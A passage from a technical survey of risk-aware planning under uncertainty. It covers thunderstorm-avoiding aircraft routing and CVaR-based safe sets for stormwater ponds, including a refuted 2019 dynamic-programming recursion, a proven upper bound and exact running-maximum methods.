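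In this comparison, the storm's centre follows a random walk, so errors in its position carry over from one minute to the next, but the recursion multiplies the covering functions as if they were independent. Exposure doesn't depend on independence. Ten minutes at 10% risk add up to one expected minute in the storm whether or not the errors persist. For the same reason, exposure is also the same for one certain minute in the storm and a 10% chance of ten minutes.

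González-Arribas, Soler and colleagues later fitted a random-walk model to satellite-based storm forecasts for Europe in *Robust Aircraft Trajectory Planning under Uncertain Convective Environments with Optimal Control* (2019). Their best-fitting value implies a typical position error of about 22 km in each direction after 15 minutes. The corresponding error for the storm in the 2017 comparison is about 4 km. Part of the difference may arise because the fitted value also has to account for changes in a storm's size and shape, which the model leaves out. The fit was nearly as good with somewhat higher or lower values, and the model often misses newly formed storms.

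They acknowledge that a reactive policy performs better because it can use information that arrives during the flight. They still prefer a fixed route because air traffic controllers have to coordinate many aircraft, and predictable routes make this easier when storms have already increased the controllers' workload.

Andrés, González-Arribas and colleagues (2021), in *Informed scenario-based RRT\*, for aircraft trajectory planning under ensemble forecasting of thunderstorms*, drop the assumption that steps are independent. They start from an ensemble, a set of equally likely forecasts, and estimate the risk on each leg of a route as the share of forecasts in which that leg hits a storm. Their method then finds a short route on which these risks add up to no more than a chosen limit. By Boole's inequality, the probability of hitting a storm anywhere on the route is at most the sum of the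 risks on its legs, so the limit holds for the whole route whether or not the forecast errors persist, provided that the ensemble is right.

Adding up the risks of the legs can be very cautious. Ten one-minute legs at 10% each add up to 100%, which is correct for the storm sweeping across the holding area but ten times too high if a single error persists through all ten legs. When the risks are small and independent, the sum is only slightly too high. Ten legs at 0.5% each add up to 5%, while the actual risk is 4.9%.

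The method runs on graphics processors and finds near-optimal routes in about ten seconds. Its main weakness is the forecasts. An ensemble typically has 10 to 50 members, so the smallest nonzero risk it can register is between 2% and 10%. In 2021, Andrés and colleagues wrote that ensembles could not yet capture thunderstorms properly, but expected better ones within five to ten years.

### Use in operation

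The airline tools described in these papers are simpler. American Airlines tested Dynamic Weather Routes for two years, and González-Arribas and colleagues cite an average saving of 6.7 minutes per flight. The system continuously searches for small route changes around storms, but Hentzen and colleagues note that it doesn't account for uncertainty in the weather. Related tools represent storms as fixed polygons, typically drawn around weather that 70% of pilots would avoid.

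*STORMY* (Andrés Endériz, 2022) describes a doctoral project, supervised by Soler and Kamgarpour, to develop a support tool for pilots and dispatchers. As of 2021, cockpit displays that combine forecasts with radar were still being researched for commercial aircraft, although pilots could already get live weather on a tablet.

Some recent planners still treat the forecast as exact, including the one in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning and Search for Flight Trajectory Planning* (2025), which leaves storm avoidance to future work. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards* (2026) accounts for uncertainty in the aircraft's arrival time. In its example over Houston, a flight plan passed a check that assumed exact timing, but with 139 seconds of uncertainty over a ten-minute segment, the aircraft could be in a hazardous area while the hazard was active.

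## Safe sets that limit the severity of the worst outcomes

In the aircraft calculations, every flight is either a success or a failure, but for a stormwater pond the size of the overflow also matters. In 2019, Chapman and colleagues, including Tomlin, proposed safe sets that limit how far, on average, the system strays outside its safe region in the worst outcomes.

### The risk-sensitive safe set

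The definition uses a violation function g, which is negative inside the safe region and zero or positive outside it. For a pond that overflows at 5 ft, g can be the water level minus 5. Let Z be the largest value of g along a path. A storm that fills the pond to a peak of 5.3 ft has Z = 0.3, and one that peaks at 4 ft has Z = −1. The risk-sensitive safe set for a fraction α and a limit r contains every starting state from which

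min over policies of CVaR_α(Z) ≤ r.

The set shrinks as α or r falls.

An earlier method by Samuelson and Yang limits the CVaR at each time separately, which can miss risk that is spread over time. Suppose a pond has a 1% chance of overflowing by 1 ft at each of ten times, and no storm causes more than one of these overflows. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of the overflow at each time is only 0.1 ft. But 10% of storms cause a 1 ft overflow at some time, so the CVaR of the largest overflow is 1 ft.

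The probabilistic safe set is a special case. If g is 1 outside the safe region and 0 inside, Z is 1 if the system ever leaves the region and 0 otherwise. At α = 1, the CVaR is the mean of Z, which is the probability of leaving, and r corresponds to the limit ε.

When g measures distance, setting r = 0 also limits the probability of a violation. If more than a fraction α of outcomes had Z above 0, the worst fraction α would all be above 0, and so would their average. A CVaR of at most 0 therefore means that Z exceeds 0 with probability at most α. (The lemma in the 2019 paper also counts paths that only touch the boundary. That version fails for a pond that always peaks at exactly 5 ft.)

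The average can still be low when a violation is severe, because negative values of g offset positive ones. Suppose 1% of storms overflow a pond by 3 ft and the rest peak 1 ft below the brim. At α = 0.05, the CVaR is (0.01 × 3 − 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = −0.2 ft, so the pond passes with r = 0. Replacing the negative values of g with 0 raises the CVaR to 0.6 ft. Chapman and colleagues (2021) allow designers to keep the negative values or replace them, depending on whether they want to favour paths that stay well inside the region.

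### A recursion with a running risk level

Dynamic programming works most easily with sums, but Z is a maximum. The 2019 method therefore replaces the maximum with a sum of exponentials. For any numbers y₁, …, y_p and any γ > 0,

max(y) ≤ (1/γ) log(exp(γy₁) + … + exp(γy_p)) ≤ max(y) + log(p)/γ.

For the numbers 1 and 3 with γ = 2, the middle expression is 3.009. Let Y be the sum of exp(γg) over all the states on a path. The method accepts a starting state if some policy keeps CVaR_α(Y) at or below exp(γr). Chapman and colleagues proved that every such state belongs to the risk-sensitive safe set, so the accepted states under-approximate that set.

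The second step is to minimise the CVaR of the sum. They adapted an algorithm published in 2015 by Yinlam Chow and three colleagues, two of whom, Aviv Tamar and Marco Pavone, also co-wrote the 2019 paper. The algorithm treats CVaR as a game in which an adversary may multiply the probability of each outcome by any factor from 0 to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. The adversary raises the average of the sum the most by putting all the probability on the worst fraction α of outcomes, and the resulting average is the CVaR.

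The algorithm splits this reweighting into steps. At each step, the adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor R, and the risk level y, which starts at α, becomes yR. Suppose that α = 0.05 and that half of all storms are heavy, including all the worst ones. The adversary doubles the probability of a heavy storm, and the risk level rises to 0.1, because the worst 5% of all storms are the worst 10% of the heavy ones. The recursion is

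J_N(s, y) = exp(γg(s)), and J_k(s, y) = exp(γg(s)) + min over controls of max over R of E[R × J_{k+1}(next state, yR)],

where R lies between 0 and 1/y and averages 1.

Chapman and colleagues conjectured, but didn't prove, that J_0 equals the lowest achievable CVaR of Y. They based their belief in the crucial equality on the 2015 paper, although they list finding a "minimax error" in that paper among Chapman's contributions.

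### The pond test

The test case was a pond with a surface of 28,292 square feet and a valve that could open or close every five minutes for four hours. Runoff took one of ten values between 8.57 and 16.65 cubic feet per second. The grid had 594 points, from 66 water levels and nine risk levels, and the calculation took 3 hours and 6 minutes on a laptop. The results suggested that the pond was too small, because even if it started empty, the CVaR of its largest violation was at least 0.25 feet for most values of α.

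To check the conjecture, they compared J_0 with estimates from 100,000 simulated storms per grid point. The largest difference was 18.7 times the simulated value and 0.95 times the computed one, so the computed value was up to about 20 times the simulated value. The discrepancies were concentrated at small α. Since Y grows exponentially with the water level and γ was 10, a factor of 20 corresponds to log(20)/10, or about 0.3 ft of water. They took the comparison as support for the conjecture, but errors this large make that support weak.

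### Why the recursion fails

The conjecture is false. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the recursion can give the wrong value and the wrong policy, no matter how fine the grid of risk levels is. They listed the 2019 paper among those affected.

Their counterexample uses rewards, so CVaR is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes, and the controller tries to maximize it. In the example, α = 0.5 and a fair coin determines what happens. On heads, the controller receives 10. On tails, it chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. If it chooses the sure 0, the worst half of outcomes are all 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it chooses the gamble, the worst half consists of the 20% of outcomes that give −50 and another 30%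 that give 10, so the CVaR is −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4.

The error comes from swapping a minimum and a maximum, which changes the order of moves. A real policy fixes the choice on tails before the adversary reweights the outcomes. In the recursion, the controller chooses after seeing the risk level, which reveals how the adversary has reweighted the coin, so it can adapt its choice in a way no real policy can. If the adversary puts all the weight on tails, the risk level there is 1, and the controller takes the gamble for its ordinary average of 40. The adversary does better by giving tails a probability of 0.6. At the resulting risk level, the gamble and the sure 0 are equally good, and the average is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

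Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to contradictory risk levels. In a similar example with α = 0.5, the recursion assigns one state a risk level of 0.5, and its policy acts cautiously there. But the paths through that state are exactly the worst half of the actual outcomes, so the level should be 1, at which the policy would act differently. They prove that the recursion gives a policy's true CVaR if and only if some assignment of risk levels fits both the worst outcomes and the policy's actions.

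The recursion makes a policy look too good when outcomes are rewards, so it makes the risk look too low when they are costs. A rescaled version of the counterexample, describing a pond, shows this. In half of storms, the water peaks exactly at the brim. In the other half, the operator chooses between a sure overflow of 0.5 ft and a gamble with a 40% chance of a 3 ft overflow and a 60% chance of a peak 4.5 ft below the brim. The lowest achievable CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0.5 ft, but the recursion gives 0.3 ft. With a limit of 0.4 ft, the recursion would classify an unsafe state as safe. The sum of exponentials in the 2019 method adds some caution, but it is not guaranteed to offset the error.

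The problem could not have shown up in the 2019 pond test. Even the lightest runoff exceeds what the valve can release, so the water never falls, and the best policy is always to keep the valve open. The recursion then only has to evaluate one fixed policy, which Hau and colleagues proved it does correctly. The overestimates in that test must have had another cause, such as the coarse grid, which had no risk levels between 0.001 and 0.05.

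### A proven bound

Chapman, Tomlin and four co-authors had replaced the recursion before the refutation appeared. In the 2021 paper, Chapman and colleagues observed that nobody knew whether the 2015 algorithm's answers were too high or too low. They proved instead that, for every policy, every α and every γ ≥ 1,

CVaR_α(Z) ≤ (1/γ) log(E[Y] / α).

The proof has three steps:

1. Z is at most (1/γ) log Y, so the CVaR of Z is at most the CVaR of (1/γ) log Y.
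2. However the adversary reweights the outcomes, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Hence CVaR_α(log Y) ≤ log CVaR_α(Y).
3. Setting t = 0 in the definition of CVaR gives CVaR_α(Y) ≤ E[Y]/α, because Y is positive.

E[Y] is the mean of a sum, so ordinary dynamic programming on the original state can minimise it. α is used only in a division at the end, so one run is enough for every α. But the computed policy is also the same for every α, so an operator worried about the worst 0.1% of storms gets the same valve settings as one who cares about the average.

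The bound also loosens as α falls. For a given policy, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the bound by log(50)/γ, or 0.39 ft at γ = 10, even if the true CVaR hardly changes. The third step loosens the bound only slightly when the worst outcomes account for most of E[Y], so the bound suits heavy-tailed risks best.

If g is never negative, each exponential is at least 1, so the method can't certify any level below a certain minimum. With 49 time points, α = 0.05 and γ = 10, the bound is at least log(49/0.05)/10, or about 0.69 ft, even for a pond that never overflows.

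A larger γ lowers this floor but moves the bound towards the worst case. The earlier pond design overflows by 3 ft in 4% of storms, and its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 2.4 ft. With a single time point, the bound is 3.56 ft at γ = 1, 2.92 ft at γ = 2 and 2.98 ft at γ = 10, and it approaches 3 ft as γ grows. The lowest bound that any γ gives is about 2.91 ft. The 2019 paper states that increasing γ narrows the gap between the two sets, but this is true only of the error from replacing the maximum.

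Chapman and colleagues chose γ by trial. Their first example was a thermostat that should keep a temperature between 20 and 21 °C for an hour, with random disturbances of up to half a degree every five minutes. They tried values of γ from 3 to 20 and simulated 100,000 runs from each starting temperature. The results were consistent with the bound, but no single γ was best for every starting temperature, α and type of disturbance. They settled on 14, which worked well for small α.

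Their second example had two stormwater tanks joined by a valve, with a two-hour horizon and γ = 22. The computed sets contained between 66% and 84% of the states in the same policy's safe set, as estimated by simulation. A better policy might have a larger safe set, so the computed sets could contain a smaller share of the full risk-sensitive safe set. The floor also matters here because, with 25 time points and α = 0.001, it is 0.46 ft, close to the smallest limit they report, 0.5 ft.

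They also proposed a measure without γ, which limits the adversary's reweighting at each step to a factor of α^(−1/T), where T is the number of steps. For α = 0.05 and 24 steps, this allows an increase of about 13% per step. Dynamic programming gives an upper bound on the measure for costs that add up over time. The measure is never higher than CVaR, so a state that passes a test based on it could still fail the CVaR test.

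### Tracking the running maximum

Chapman, Fauß and Smith solved the original problem exactly in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021), which Tomlin did not coauthor. They add the largest violation so far, z, to the state. For each threshold t in the definition of CVaR, dynamic programming finds the policy that minimises the average excess E[max(Z − t, 0)], where Z is the final value of z. A search over t then minimises t + E[max(Z − t, 0)]/α. Because both steps are minimisations, their order doesn't matter, which rules out the error in the 2019 recursion.

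The best control depends on the extra variable. For example, once a pond has overflowed by 1 ft, a later overflow of 0.5 ft does not increase Z, so the operator can concentrate on preventing overflows of more than 1 ft.

The exact method takes more computing time because the state has one more dimension and the calculation must be repeated for each threshold. They compared four designs for a two-tank system that can spill into a combined sewer, which carries both stormwater and sewage. The exact method took about 54 hours on 30 processor cores, while the 2021 bound takes about 10 minutes per design on a laptop. The table shows how much each design change enlarged the safe set for a limit of 1 ft.

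| Change to the design | Exact, α = 0.05 | Bound, α = 0.05 | Exact, α = 0.00005 | Bound, α = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump instead of valve | 210% | 360% | 900% | 1,400% |
| Second tank 20% larger | 71% | 130% | 330% | 530% |
| Extra outlet from first tank | 6.8% | 5.9% | 5.4% | 3.1% |

The bound overestimates the two larger effects but ranks the changes correctly. They therefore recommend using the bound to screen many designs and the exact method to study the few that remain.

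Wei, Fauß and Chapman (2021), in *CVaR-based Safety Analysis in the Infinite Time Horizon Setting*, extended the exact method to systems that run indefinitely. The best policy then depends on the state and the running maximum but not on time. Their stormwater example took 81 hours to compute on 32 cores. They stopped after 300 steps, when the last 20 had changed the results by less than 0.005 ft.

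This stopping rule doesn't guarantee that the computed risk is close to the true risk, which it approaches from below. Runoff is independent from step to step, so any possible streak of heavy runoff is certain to occur eventually. But a streak with a one-in-a-million chance of starting at each step has only about a 0.03% chance of occurring within 300 steps, so it would barely affect the computed CVaR at α = 0.05.

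The exact method generally needs a different threshold, and so a different policy, for each α. Godbout and Durand proved that a single policy indexed by state and risk level can't always be optimal for every starting α, although the 2015 algorithm had seemed to produce one. In their example, the running risk level at one state is 0.5 whether α starts at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, but the best action there is different for each α. They recommend computing a separate policy for each level of risk that matters.
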